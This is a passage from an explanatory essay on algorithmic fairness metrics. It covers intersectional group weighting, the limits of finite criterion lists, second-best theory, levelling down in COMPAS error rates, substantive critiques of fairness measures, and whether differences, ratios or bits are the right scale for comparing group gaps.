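P(g) × |P(selected | g) − P(selected)|.

A system is fair to level γ if this product is at most γ for every group in the class. For the black women in the example, the product is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. With 1,000 applicants, this means black women got 125 fewer loans than they would have at the overall rate. For false positive rates, the formula uses the share of the population that belongs to the group and lacks the property.

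The largest product gives each system a single number, so we can compare any two systems, whereas Stewart's ordering leaves some pairs unranked. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding this number is essentially as hard as learning to predict the system's decisions from people's protected attributes, which can take impractically long even for simple kinds of rules. In practice, ordinary learning methods often work. Kearns and colleagues used data on crime in American communities to train a predictor with roughly equal false positive rates across all groups that a linear rule could define from 18 attributes.

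### Should small groups count for less?

The formula gives small groups less weight because chance can easily produce a large gap in them, just as it can at small employers. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates how many members of a group of a given size must get a bad outcome before a test can detect bias.

Combining attributes quickly produces very small groups. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, estimate that a European audit might have to cover 2,592 groups. A lender with 2,000 applicants would average fewer than one applicant per group. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) objects that it is also unclear when to stop dividing groups.

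But weighting by size lowers the standard for small groups. Himmelreich and colleagues note that the formula allows a gap ten times as large for a group one tenth the size. With γ = 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1 percent of the population has no protection, because even the largest possible gap, 1, passes.

Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, consider a system that selects 80 percent of a majority and 10 percent of a minority. If the minority is half of the population, the violation is 0.175. If the minority is 1 percent, the violation is only 0.007, although each minority member still has a 10 percent chance of being selected. Foulds and colleagues prefer to limit the ratio between any two groups' chances, regardless of the groups' sizes.

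The weighting can also discourage data collection, according to Himmelreich and colleagues. Suppose a model is right 85 percent of the time overall but only 15 percent of the time for a group that makes up 1 percent of the data. The weighted gap in accuracy is 0.007. If the developer collects more data and the group's share doubles, the weighted gap roughly doubles, even though the model treats nobody worse.

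Weighting groups by size makes sense if we want to limit how many people a system disadvantages, but not if we want to know how badly it treats each of them. *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness* (2022) separates these questions by setting one limit on the gap and another on the share of people who may face a gap above that limit. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this still permits severe discrimination against a few people.

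They would rather require the model to be accurate enough for every group and state who bears the burden of proof. Suppose the model must be correct at least 70 percent of the time for each group, and it is correct for 16 of the 20 members of a small group. An optimist, who presumes that the model is fair until the data show otherwise, would pass it. A pessimist, who wants proof of fairness, would fail it, because its true accuracy for the group could easily be below 70 percent. The advantage is that a lack of data no longer looks like a small violation.

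### Can a longer list of criteria certify fairness?

We can also extend coverage by checking more criteria for the same two groups. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that a model that meets every criterion we check may still violate another, however many we check. In its framework, a criterion compares the average of some quantity between two groups. For equal selection rates, the quantity is 1 for people the lender approves and 0 for everyone else.

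Suppose three people in group A earn 20,000, 20,000 and 50,000 euros, and three in group B earn 10,000, 40,000 and 40,000. Both groups have an average income of 30,000 and the same variance, so they pass checks for equal averages and equal variances. But a lender that requires an income of at least 30,000 approves one person from group A and two from group B. A third check could detect this difference, but other groups could pass all three checks and still differ.

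The general proof represents the difference between the two groups' data as an arrow and each criterion as a direction. The groups meet a criterion if the arrow is at right angles to the criterion's direction. In ordinary space, an arrow can be at right angles to two directions and still point along a third. Describing every possible difference between two sets of data can take infinitely many dimensions, so for any finite list of criteria, some arrow is at right angles to all of their directions. Groups whose difference is that arrow meet every criterion on the list but violate the criterion given by the arrow's own direction.

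Let δ be the arrow and v₁, …, vₘ the criteria. Meeting every criterion means that the inner product ⟨vᵢ, δ⟩ = 0 for each i. If the groups' data differ, δ is not zero, so the criterion δ/‖δ‖ has a violation of ‖δ‖, the length of the arrow, which is the largest violation any criterion of length 1 can have. Unlike the conflict between calibration and separation, this result holds even if the groups have equal base rates.

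A longer list still helps, because it limits how large an undetected difference can be. The best criteria to check are the directions in which people's data vary most when we pool the two groups. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances in these directions. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that if the groups meet the best m criteria, the remaining difference is at most

R × λₘ₊₁ʳ,

where R and r limit how much of the difference can lie in directions with little variation. The values R = 2 and r = 1/2 work for any two groups, so the limit is 2√λₘ₊₁. The possible differences form a stretched ball, an ellipsoid, and each criterion removes one dimension. It is best to remove the longest axes first, and the largest difference left is then as long as the next axis. No other choice of m criteria gives a better guarantee. The limit shrinks as the list grows, but it never reaches zero if the data vary in infinitely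 many directions.

Matsui Smola and Smola tested this on three datasets. The percentages in the table are of the arrow's squared length, so 10 percent corresponds to about a third of the length.

| Data | Groups | Criteria needed to leave 10 percent | Left by one tailored criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | Men and women | 12 | 0.6% |
| COMPAS | Black and white defendants | 2 | 1.7% |
| California income | White and non-white people | 30 | 4.2% |

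The researchers estimated the direction of the arrow from separate data and used it as the tailored criterion, which left little more than noise. The number of criteria is therefore a poor measure of coverage, since one well-chosen criterion can detect more than thirty others can. The order of more familiar criteria, such as equal average age or equal average working hours, also matters. On the Adult data, the researchers needed 34 of these to leave 10 percent when they followed the order of the columns, but only 4 when they started with the largest differences.

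### Is identical data a standard of fairness?

In the theorem, any difference between the groups' data counts as unfairness that the list has missed. If the data were identical, any system that ignored group membership would give both groups the same mix of decisions. But a difference in data is not unfair in itself. Among the numerical features, the tailored criterion was most closely related to hours worked in the Adult data and to age in the COMPAS data. It would be odd to call a lender unfair because its male and female applicants work different hours, especially if it doesn't use that information. Matsui Smola and Smola acknowledge that whether a difference matters depends on the application. They have therefore proved that no finite list can rule out every difference, which is a weaker claim than that no finite list can certify fairness.

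Their benchmark also conflicts with Stewart's ideal. If base rates differ, a perfect predictor violates independence because it selects each group at its base rate. Someone who thinks perfect prediction is fair therefore cannot consistently think that fairness requires equal score distributions across groups.

A short list of checks can be complete for a single yes-or-no decision because the decision has only two possible values. One check is enough to establish independence, and two are enough for separation. Matsui Smola and Smola accept that finitely many criteria suffice when the data can take only finitely many values. Their theorem is more worrying for a credit bureau, because lenders may use its detailed files in ways nobody has checked.

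Foulds and colleagues give a reason to take the benchmark more seriously, arguing that differences in measured merit or risk often result from racism, poverty and other unfair disadvantages. If people's potential is about the same in every group, outcomes in a fair world would usually be about the same too, apart from legitimate differences such as which department students apply to. This is a plausible ideal for a society, but a lender can do only part of what it requires. Even if it approved both groups at the same rate, the applicants would still have gone to unequal schools.

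## The case that a degree has no moral meaning of its own

A lender that cuts the gap in its false positive rates from 0.15 to 0.10 has moved closer to separation. Sceptics deny that this has to be progress, because a smaller gap can leave a system as unjust as before or make it worse. In their view, the number has no moral meaning until we know what produced it and what will follow from it.

### The theory of second best

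In a perfectly competitive market, nobody can gain without someone else losing. In 1956 Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that making a real economy more like such a market does not always help, contrary to what many economists had inferred from this. If something prevents an economy from meeting one condition of the ideal, the other conditions, "although still attainable, are, in general, no longer desirable" (quoted in Wiens, 2019, *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*). Economists call this result the theory of second best.

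In an example from Amartya Sen, a person might like red wine best and white wine second but dislike a blend of the two, although the blend is closer to red wine than white wine is. Few people would expect the blend to be good. The theorem is more surprising because it covers cases in which small changes to an option change its value only slightly, and in those cases people might expect options closer to the best one to be better.

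Its conditions are as follows. Let x₁, …, xₙ be quantities that can vary continuously. F(x₁, …, xₙ) is the overall value of a combination, and G(x₁, …, xₙ) = 0 limits which combinations are possible. Fᵢ is the value of a little more of xᵢ, and Gᵢ is how much of the limit it uses up. At the best possible combination,

Fᵢ/Fₙ = Gᵢ/Gₙ for every i.

This means we would willingly trade one quantity for another at exactly the rate the limit allows. A second-best problem arises when one of these equalities cannot hold, so that F₁/Fₙ = k × G₁/Gₙ for some k other than 1. The best remaining combination then generally breaks the other equalities too. Exceptions require F and G to meet strict "separability" conditions, which restrict how the quantities interact.

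Nothing in the mathematics is specific to markets. Wiens applies it to societies that we judge by their freedom, equality and security. Suppose each has a level between 0 and 1, a society's value is the product of the three levels, and the levels can add up to at most 1.5. The best society has 0.5 of each and a value of 0.125. Now suppose freedom has to be twice as high as security. We could still keep freedom and equality equal, as they are in the ideal, with levels of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3 and a value of 0.108. But we would do better with 0.67 for freedom, 0.5 for equality and 0.33 for security, which gives 0.111. (Wiens uses a different limit, under which the two ideal balances reduce to the same equation, so anything that breaks one automatically breaks the other.)

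Wiens also shows that many obstacles do not have this effect. If the only obstacle were that equality could not rise above 0.4, the best levels of freedom and security would be 0.55 each, which keeps their ideal balance. This limits what the theorem implies for fairness, because criteria such as independence and separation prescribe a level, a gap of zero, and the theorem is not about obstacles like an unavoidable gap.

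But sceptics don't need the full theorem. When equality is stuck at 0.4, freedom should be 0.55, although its ideal level is 0.5. So a level that is right in the ideal case can be wrong when something else is not ideal, and a gap of zero can be wrong for the same reason.

Suppose the lender adds a model's points to its loan officers' points and approves everyone with a total of at least 110. Without bias, the totals of creditworthy applicants would be spread evenly between 100 and 150 in both groups, and 80 percent of them would get a loan. But the officers give applicants from group B 10 points too few, and the model happens to give them 10 too many. The lender can't retrain its officers this year, but it can correct the model.

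| Model's bias toward group B | Officers' bias against group B | Creditworthy applicants approved, group A | Creditworthy applicants approved, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 10 points | 80% | 80% |
| 5 points | 10 points | 80% | 70% |
| 0 points | 10 points | 80% | 60% |

An auditor who tests only the model will report steady progress toward separation while 60 of the 300 creditworthy applicants in group B lose their loans.

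Measuring the gap in the final decisions works in this case, but final decisions also interact with what comes after them. If group B pays much higher interest than group A, for example, closing a gap in approval rates could leave more of group B's members with debts they can't repay. Lenders rarely know about all such interactions. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng has argued that when neither the ideal nor the true second best is achievable, the best policy in quite general circumstances is to meet the ideal's conditions one at a time. Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, disputes this, arguing that the effect of any one change on welfare depends on its context. If Lipsey is right, a lender has to check the effect of closing each gap rather than close gaps by default, as Ng's argument would allow.

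### Levelling down

A lender or a court can close a gap between two groups by treating the better-off group worse, without helping anyone in the other. This does only harm, even when we know exactly how the change works. One such gap appeared in Broward County, where COMPAS wrongly labeled a larger share of black than of white defendants high risk among those who had no new arrest.

| | Black defendants wrongly labeled | White defendants wrongly labeled | Gap |
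|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 45% | 23% | 22 points |
| Levelling down halfway | 45% | 34% | 11 points |
| Levelling down fully | 45% | 45% | 0 |
| Levelling up | 23% | 23% | 0 |

Levelling down fully would mislabel another 220 of every 1,000 white defendants in this position and make no black defendant better off. It would still close the gap, just as fixing the errors that hurt black defendants would. A partial correction is no safer, since levelling down halfway would halve the gap by mislabeling another 110 per 1,000.

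A system can also get much worse while its gap stays at zero. Lending Policy 1 satisfies separation exactly and gives loans to 640 creditworthy applicants. If the lender canceled half of its loans at random, only 320 of those applicants would keep theirs, but separation would still hold. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, describe a judge who denies parole to everyone, regardless of the facts. Each defendant can complain about how the judge should have treated them, even though the judge treated nobody else better.

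One could defend the metric by saying that fairness concerns only how people fare relative to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some people understand algorithmic fairness this way. On this view, levelling down makes the court fairer but makes things worse overall. The position is consistent and has some appeal, since black defendants could no longer complain that the tool's mistakes fall mainly on them. But it makes a higher degree of fairness at most one consideration among several. It also implies that mislabeling 220 more people per 1,000 is an improvement in some respect, which many people will find hard to accept.

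Levelling down is easy to detect if an auditor publishes each group's rates and not just the difference between them. It is therefore more a problem with summarizing unfairness in a single number, whether a difference, a ratio or a number of bits, than with comparing groups.

### A perfect score in an unjust system

Publishing the rates would not satisfy critics who think that comparing groups at the moment of decision misses most of what matters. A tool that correctly predicted every new arrest in Broward County would satisfy both separation and sufficiency, but it would label 51 percent of black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants high risk. Green (2022) argues in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* that even a perfect risk tool would perpetuate racial inequality. In Green's view, past and present discrimination has created the conditions that put black Americans at higher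 risk of committing crimes, so courts that jailed them because of that risk would punish them for the effects of that discrimination.

Green calls the usual approach "formal" because it is limited to whether a single decision, taken in isolation, treats like cases alike. A "substantive" approach also covers why the groups differ and what happens to people who get a bad result. This suggests two kinds of reform. A government can reduce differences in risk before anyone goes to court, for instance by extending access to education, welfare and affordable housing. That would bring the base rates closer together and ease the conflict between separation and sufficiency. A government can also make the conflict matter less by making a high score less harmful, offering defendants support instead of jailing them. Several jurisdictions have stopped seeking pretrial detention for misdemeanors and non-violent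 felonies, and Green reports no increase in reoffending there.

Green still considers formal metrics appropriate when the differences between groups do not reflect a social hierarchy and the decisions do not make one worse. A gap of 0.1 may therefore be a good guide to fairness in one setting and nearly irrelevant in another, and we need to study the society around the decision to know which.

Fazelpour and Lipton think the problem is how researchers use ideals. John Rawls proposed working out what a perfectly just society would look like and then judging real societies by how far they deviate from it, a method philosophers call ideal theory. Fazelpour and Lipton argue that researchers apply the same method on a small scale when they use fairness metrics, choosing an ideal of equality between groups and treating the size of a gap as the distance from it.

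The size of a gap does not show what caused it. In American higher education, the gaps in representation between white and Asian students and between white and black students both violate independence. But the gap that seems to favor Asian students arose despite discrimination against them, while the gap that disfavors black students arose because of discrimination. Most metrics treat the groups as interchangeable, so someone who sees only the numbers might prescribe the same remedy for both gaps.

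The remedy can also hurt the people it should help. Lipton and two colleagues had earlier studied algorithms that must not use gender but must accept men and women at equal rates. On admissions data from a graduate computer science program, such an algorithm used applicants' fields of interest as a substitute for gender. It favored fields with more women, such as human-computer interaction, and penalized applicants in male-dominated fields such as machine learning. This left women in machine learning worse off, even though the program lacked them most.

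Fazelpour and Lipton still consider many metrics "useful diagnostics" that can alert people to disparities worth investigating. They object to optimizing the metrics blindly, which they call "as likely to cause harm as to mitigate it". They support this with examples rather than a count of successes and failures, so "as likely" is better read as a warning than as an estimate.

Narayanan (2026), who co-wrote the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, goes further in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* A category error applies a concept to the wrong kind of thing, as when someone asks how heavy Tuesday is. Narayanan thinks asking whether an algorithm is fair is effectively such an error if the question concerns only its statistical properties. In his view, fairness belongs to the whole decision-making system, including the institution, its staff and the people affected.

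Narayanan asks whether using COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in it. Someone might still object to jailing people for crimes they have not committed, or to scores that defendants can't understand or challenge. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked survey respondents to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. They concluded that even short periods in jail do such grave harm that no existing tool can identify people risky enough to justify detaining them. If they are right, COMPAS's false positive rates were not the main problem with using it to jail people.

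Narayanan's evidence from Kentucky is the most direct. When the state introduced a risk tool, white defendants benefited more than black defendants because judges in mostly white rural counties eased bail more than judges in racially mixed urban counties did. The disparity did not arise because the tool was more biased than the judges, and no test of the tool's scores would have revealed it.

Equal treatment by a hiring tool can be worthless. A journalistic investigation found that Retorio, a video analysis tool, gave the same candidate a much higher score when someone digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses. A tool like this could select men and women at equal rates without predicting who can do the job. Employers also use such tools mainly for low-paid work, such as retail and call centers, so any harm falls mostly on people with lower incomes. A metric that covers a single tool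 can't measure that pattern.

"Category error" is still too strong a description for some systems. When a judge can ignore a score, the gap in scores may differ greatly from the gap in outcomes. But if a lender's software approves and refuses applications on its own, its error rates are the lender's error rates, and a creditworthy applicant it refuses doesn't get the loan. Those rates describe what happens to applicants, even if they leave out much of what makes the lending just or unjust.

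### Not a measure of justice, but possibly evidence

These critics give strong reasons to think that a fairness score is not an amount of justice. They would need a different argument to show that the score carries no information about justice. That argument would have to show that learning the score never gives us a reason to change our minds about how just a system is, whatever else we know.

Hertweck and Räz, who defined the degrees of fairness, accept the first claim. They write that better metric values do not mean that fairness has been achieved, "even incrementally". They point out that a tool for bail decisions could satisfy independence and still seem unjust to anyone who opposes cash bail. But they think trading off metrics can be a reasonable way to improve fairness if people have first looked for more substantial reforms. Such improvements need support from something other than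 the metrics.

The second claim is much less plausible. Suppose an agency supervises 100 lenders, 20 of which discriminate against group B. Large gaps in approval rates occur at 16 of the 20 that discriminate and at 16 of the 80 that don't, where the gaps have innocent causes.

| | Discriminates | Does not discriminate | Share that discriminates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gap | 16 | 16 | 50% |
| Small gap | 4 | 64 | 6% |

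Before looking at the gaps, the agency should assume that any given lender has a 20 percent chance of being a discriminator. A large gap raises this to 50 percent, and a small gap lowers it to about 6 percent. The gap therefore helps the agency decide where to send inspectors, but it does not measure how badly a lender behaves, since half of the lenders with large gaps have done nothing wrong.

The strength of this evidence also depends on the context. If large gaps were equally common among lenders that discriminate and lenders that don't, a large gap would not help the agency identify discrimination. A large gap is also less likely to indicate discrimination in a market where few lenders discriminate. So a gap of 0.1 has no general meaning, even for someone who uses it only as a warning sign.

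A large gap also becomes a less reliable sign of discrimination when lenders try to close it. Suppose 8 of the 16 discriminating lenders with large gaps close them by refusing more applicants from group A, while treating group B as badly as before. The share of lenders with large gaps that discriminate then falls from 50 to 33 percent (8 of the remaining 24), while the share among lenders with small gaps rises from 6 to 16 percent. This is one reason to agree with Narayanan that metrics are at best diagnostics and should never be constraints that a system has to satisfy. Yet Fazelpour and Lipton cite the hiring company Pymetrics, which called its system "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias" based on one metric, equal selection rates.

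Some critics would not keep the metrics at the center of the field, even as warnings. In *The Injustice of Fairness*, Davis and Williams (2026) argue that algorithmic ethics should replace fairness with repair and redress. Their proposal concerns the field's aim, though, and people who want to repair an injustice still need to find out who has suffered it. They often start by looking at differences in how groups fare.

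### Comparing systems without an ideal

Sen's work supports both sides. He argues that knowing what a perfectly just society looks like is neither necessary nor sufficient for comparing real ones. It is not sufficient because two societies can fall short of the ideal in different respects, and the one that resembles it more may be worse, as in the wine example. It is not necessary because we can often see that ending a particular injustice would be an improvement, just as we can tell which of two mountains is higher without knowing the height of Everest.

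Sahlgren's *When the Ideal Does Not Compute* applies Sen's argument to machine learning. A lender choosing between two models needs a way to compare them, but it need not assume that the best model would have a gap of zero. It can ask which of the available options, including its current process, does better than the others in several respects. This avoids treating a gap as a distance from perfect justice. But a lender that compares models only by their gaps will still prefer one that levels down. Sen's argument therefore supports comparing options for fairness but does not support any particular metric, and Sahlgren acknowledges that even a comparison requires some standard.

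Philosophers disagree about how far to follow Sen. *Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010), a post on the philosophy blog Crooked Timber, rejects the claim that theories of perfect justice are redundant but agrees that philosophers should give more attention to changes that would reduce injustice. Estlund (2016), in *Just and Juster*, observes that if we could rank the available options from less to more just, we would not need a line between just and unjust to choose well. This makes it harder to claim that the tolerance itself marks where fairness begins, though an agency may still need a line to decide when to act.

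Stewart replies to Sen that fairness criteria are made for imperfect cases, and quotes a related point by Di Bello and Gong. A tool whose scores perfectly matched everyone's real risk might be fair even if it violated some statistical criterion, but the same violation could be a moral problem in a tool whose scores did not match. This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses a criterion because it fails in an idealized example. It is a weaker answer to the theory of second best, which also concerns imperfect cases.

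### Which positions the objections affect

The objections apply most strongly to using bits of information about group membership as a measure of unfairness, because a lender can reduce those bits to zero by levelling down. A small number of bits still guarantees that later decisions based on the score will not produce a large gap between groups, since that guarantee is mathematical and makes no claim about justice.

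A tolerance is defensible if an agency uses it to decide where to investigate, as federal agencies did with the four-fifths rule. It is much harder to defend as a certificate of fairness. Narayanan also doubts that scholars can decide which gaps are acceptable. In 2016 an investigation found that white residents in the United States were more than twice as likely as black residents to live in neighborhoods where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it had chosen the neighborhoods for efficiency and cost. Narayanan thinks democratic politics should decide how much of the country's past injustice a delivery company should correct, because one can invent a fairness definition to support almost any answer.

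People who measure unfairness by the strength of complaints can resist levelling down if they also count complaints about not getting what one is owed, regardless of what others receive. The 220 newly mislabeled defendants would all have such a complaint. Green's objection is harder to answer. A black defendant whom a perfect tool correctly labels high risk has no complaint about its accuracy, but may well have one about the conditions that raised the risk and about being jailed for it. Anyone who counts these complaints needs to know far more than predictions, outcomes and group membership.

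Counting the groups for which a system meets a criterion does not rule out levelling down either. A lender that gives every applicant the same score meets separation however the applicants are grouped. Requiring calibration for every group does rule this out, because only a perfect predictor can achieve it, but Green describes a perfect predictor that perpetuates injustice. Stewart can reply that perfect prediction is enough for an assessment to be fair, which leaves open whether a court should jail people based on that assessment.

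## Whether there is one right scale

An agency that uses gaps only to decide where to send inspectors still has to know which of two gaps is larger. But the gap between two selection rates can be expressed as a difference, a ratio or a number of bits, and these measures sometimes rank two lenders in opposite orders.

### What a scale allows us to say

Which comparisons between numbers are meaningful depends on the scale. *Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness* (2019) gives the example of restaurant ratings, where two stars are better than one but how much better is undefined. Such a scale is ordinal. On an interval scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, equal differences mean the same thing everywhere on the scale, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10 because the zero is arbitrary. A ratio scale, such as length, has a true zero, so one rod can be twice as long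 as another.

| Scale | What we could say about fairness |
|---|---|
| Ordinal | The new model is fairer than the old one |
| Interval | The second update improved fairness by as much as the first |
| Ratio | The old model was twice as unfair as the new one |

On most metrics, zero means perfect fairness, so a ratio scale would let us say that one system is "twice as unfair" as another. To say that one is "twice as fair", we would also need a point at which a system has no fairness at all.

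Selection-rate gaps are on a ratio scale, so a gap of 10 percentage points is twice as large as a gap of 5, but it isn't necessarily twice as unfair. Suppose a lender replaces its model twice, reducing the gap from 0.30 to 0.20 and then to 0.05. The second improvement is larger, at 0.15 compared with 0.10. But if we square the gaps, they become 0.09, 0.04 and 0.0025, and the first improvement is larger. Both measures rank the three models in the same order. Unless we have a reason to prefer the gap to its square, we can say only that each model is fairer than the one before.

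We have reason to treat length as a ratio scale because two one-metre rods laid end to end reach as far as a two-metre rod. Unfairness has no obvious equivalent, except perhaps in the number of people with a complaint. If one court wrongly labels 220 more people per 1,000 in one group than in another, and a second court 110 more, the first produces twice as many excess complaints. That would justify treating the difference as a ratio scale, but only if all the complaints are equally serious and add up, which Temkin's examples of inequality make doubtful.

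### Two systems and five measures

System X selects 50 percent of one group and 40 percent of another. System Y selects 10 percent and 5 percent. In the table, a ratio of 1 means equality. The odds ratio compares the groups' odds of selection, and each group's odds are the number selected divided by the number rejected.

| Measure | System X | System Y | Fairer system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 0.10 | 0.05 | Y |
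| Ratio of selection rates | 0.80 | 0.50 | X |
| Ratio of rejection rates | 0.83 | 0.95 | Y |
| Odds ratio | 0.67 | 0.47 | X |
| Bits, for equally large groups | 0.0073 | 0.0066 | Y, barely |

Both verdicts are based on real differences between X and Y. In the disfavored group, X selects 100 fewer people per 1,000 than it would at the other group's rate, while Y selects only 50 fewer. But members of the disfavored group have four-fifths of the other group's chance of being selected under X, and only half under Y.

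The choice of scale can also decide whether a system passes. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) follows a common research convention that a difference below 0.1 is broadly acceptable. Y easily meets this standard but falls far short of the four-fifths rule. X is exactly at both thresholds.

### Counting approvals or refusals

The two ratios in the table conflict, although they describe the same decisions. Medical researchers have the same problem when they choose between counting deaths and counting survivors. Shannin and Brumback (2022), in *Death or survival, which you measure may affect conclusions*, compare COVID-19 patients in Mexico and Italy early in the pandemic. Among patients in their forties, 7.5 percent died in Mexico and 0.9 percent in Italy. Among those in their sixties, 25.3 percent died in Mexico and 10.6 percent in Italy.

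Mexico's disadvantage was greater among the younger patients when measured by the ratio of death rates, which was 8.3 for them and 2.4 for the older patients. But it was greater among the older patients when measured by the ratio of survival rates, since Italians in their sixties were 20 percent more likely to survive than Mexicans of that age, and Italians in their forties only 7 percent more likely. The difference between the countries' rates was also larger for the older patients, and it is the same size whether we count deaths or survivals. If the countries' health systems explained the whole gap, which Shannin and Brumback assume only for illustration, Italian care would save one life for every 7 older patients or every 15 younger ones. An official deciding whom to treat first would want that figure.

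The odds ratio doesn't depend on which outcome we count either. Shannin and Brumback prove that if the two simple ratios agree, the difference and the odds ratio agree with them. They also calculate that all their measures agree in five-sixths of randomly drawn cases, but this includes the half of cases where the two effects have opposite signs and the measures cannot disagree. In the other half, the measures disagree a third of the time, which is the more relevant figure for comparing two lenders that both disfavor the same group.

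A lender can improve the ratio of two groups' approval rates and worsen the ratio of their refusal rates just by approving more people. Suppose the groups' approval rates rise from 50 and 40 percent to 90 and 84 percent. The ratio of approval rates improves from 0.80 to 0.93, while the ratio of refusal rates worsens from 0.83 to 0.63. *Race and Mortality Revisited* describes the same pattern in medicine: as survival improves, relative differences in survival tend to shrink and relative differences in mortality tend to grow. Researchers often use the two measures interchangeably without noticing that they can move in opposite directions.

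### Bits and normalized scores

Bits make small gaps look very small. Suppose two equally large groups have selection rates of p + d/2 and p − d/2, so that d is the gap and p the average. The mutual information between decision and group is then H(p), the entropy of a decision with probability p, minus the average entropy at the two groups' rates. Over short distances the entropy curve is close to a parabola with a second derivative of −1/(ln 2 × p(1 − p)), which gives

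I(R;A) ≈ d² / (8 ln 2 × p(1 − p)).

Halving the gap therefore cuts the bits to about a quarter. Lending Policy 2's gap of 0.22 is less than twice Policy 1's gap of 0.12, but Policy 2 has about three and a half times as many bits. Policy 1, with an average selection rate of 0.44, scores about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who sees only that score might think the gap is negligible, although Policy 1 fails the four-fifths rule. Even selection rates of 75 and 25 percent score only 0.19.

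We could take the square root, which gives 0.10 for Policy 1 and 0.19 for Policy 2. This keeps the ranking but changes how much worse Policy 2 looks. X and Y nearly tie because the term p(1 − p) in the formula is small when selection is rare, so Y's gap of 5 points counts for more than the same gap would at a selection rate of 50 percent.

A scale from 0 to 1 seems to make scores comparable. *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings* (2022) treats fixed upper and lower limits as particularly necessary for quantifying unfairness and comparing rankings objectively. Hertweck and Räz obtain such limits by dividing each violation by an entropy:

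- independence: I(R;A) / H(A)
- separation: I(R;A|Y) / H(A|Y)
- sufficiency: I(Y;A|R) / H(A|R)

The first two denominators depend only on the applicants and their outcomes. The third, H(A|R), is the uncertainty about a person's group once the prediction is known, so it has to be recalculated for every model. It equals H(A) − I(R;A), so it is smaller for models whose predictions reveal more about group membership.

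Normalizing can reverse a ranking. Suppose two equally large groups have repayment rates of 65 and 35 percent. One model gives everybody the same score. Its sufficiency violation is 0.066 bits and its denominator is 1. A second model gives half of each group a score that nobody in the other group gets. Everyone else gets a third score, at which 70 percent of one group and 30 percent of the other repay. The second model's violation is smaller, at 0.059 bits, because the score already identifies the group for half of the applicants. But its denominator is 0.5, so its normalized violation is 0.119, which is larger than the first model's 0.066.

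The upper limit can also be impossible to reach. If only 1 percent of applicants default, there are just 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the outcome. If the applicants also fall into two equally large groups, and a model's scores carry no information about which group an applicant belongs to, its normalized sufficiency violation cannot exceed 0.08, however different the groups' default rates are.

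Dividing by the largest achievable gap would solve this problem but would measure something different. System X selects 45 percent of people on average, so with equally large groups its gap could be at most 90 points. Y's could be at most 15. X's actual gap is a ninth of its maximum and Y's is a third, so X is fairer by this measure, although Y is fairer by the plain difference. For average selection rates below one half, this normalized gap ranks systems in the same order as the ratio of selection rates.

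### The case for ratios

*No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) argues that ratios show disproportionate harm better than differences do. A difference of 1 percentage point hardly matters if a model is wrong for 51 percent of one group and 50 percent of another, but if the error rates are 2 percent and 1 percent, members of one group face twice the risk. A ratio also means the same thing in every field, because 1.5 is always a 50 percent higher risk, and epidemiologists already use ratios as their standard measure of disproportionate harm.

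The argument for comparing error rates by their ratio is strongest when errors are rare and serious. If a hospital's fatal mistakes are twice as common in one group as in another, it should probably look for the reason, even if they are rare in both. But a difference of 1 percentage point is one extra error per 100 people whatever the starting rate, and each error may do just as much harm. A 50 percent higher risk can mean 5 extra errors per 10,000 people or 1,500, depending on the starting rate.

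The difference between two groups' error rates can shrink even as the relative disparity grows, if errors become rarer in both groups but proportionally more so in the group that already had fewer. Than considers this a fault of the difference, because it can hide the growing relative disparity. *Implicit Value Judgments in the Measurement of Health Inequalities* (Harper, King and colleagues, 2010) describes a real case that could lead to the opposite conclusion. Between 1990 and 2005, deaths from prostate cancer in the United States fell by 31 percent among black men and 36 percent among white men. The ratio of the death rates rose from 2.18 to 2.38, while the difference fell from 42.3 to 31.3 deaths per 100,000.

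Harper and colleagues then imagine that the rates fall further, from 54 and 22.7 deaths per 100,000 to 2.2 and 1.0. The ratio would be slightly worse than in 1990, but it is hard to believe that the situation would be worse. They conclude that relying on the ratio alone implicitly treats equality as all that matters. Singling out the ratio is a little unfair, since the difference does not reflect overall levels either. For example, selection rates of 50 and 40 percent have the same difference as rates of 20 and 10 percent.

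Than handles very small rates in one of the theorems by keeping the denominator of the ratio from falling below a floor c, so the measure is a/max(b, c), where a and b are the two groups' risks. With a floor of 10 deaths per 100,000, Harper and colleagues' hypothetical improvement would reduce the measure from 2.38 to 0.22. This is sensible, but someone has to decide which rates are too small to matter, which is a judgment about how bad the harm is. Ratios also require a decision about which outcome counts as the harm. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, a low ratio is bad for minority applicants if the model predicts who will pass the bar exam, while a high ratio is bad for them if it predicts who will default.

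### Two forms of base rate tracking

Stewart gives a different kind of reason for preferring differences, one that concerns base rate tracking, which the philosopher Benjamin Eva proposed. The original, difference form requires the average score minus the base rate to be equal across groups, while the ratio form uses the average score divided by the base rate.

In Stewart's example, two of three black people have the property and all three score 5/6. One of three white people has it, and all three score 1/2. The average score is 1/6 above the base rate in both groups, so the difference form of base rate tracking holds. But the ratios of average score to base rate are 1.25 and 1.5, so the ratio form fails. Eva's reasons for base rate tracking support both forms equally, and the two forms conflict with separation in the same circumstances.

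Stewart compares what the difference and ratio forms require if they hold for every way of dividing people into groups. The difference form then requires perfect prediction, while the ratio form requires only that everyone with the property has the same score and everyone without it has a score of 0.

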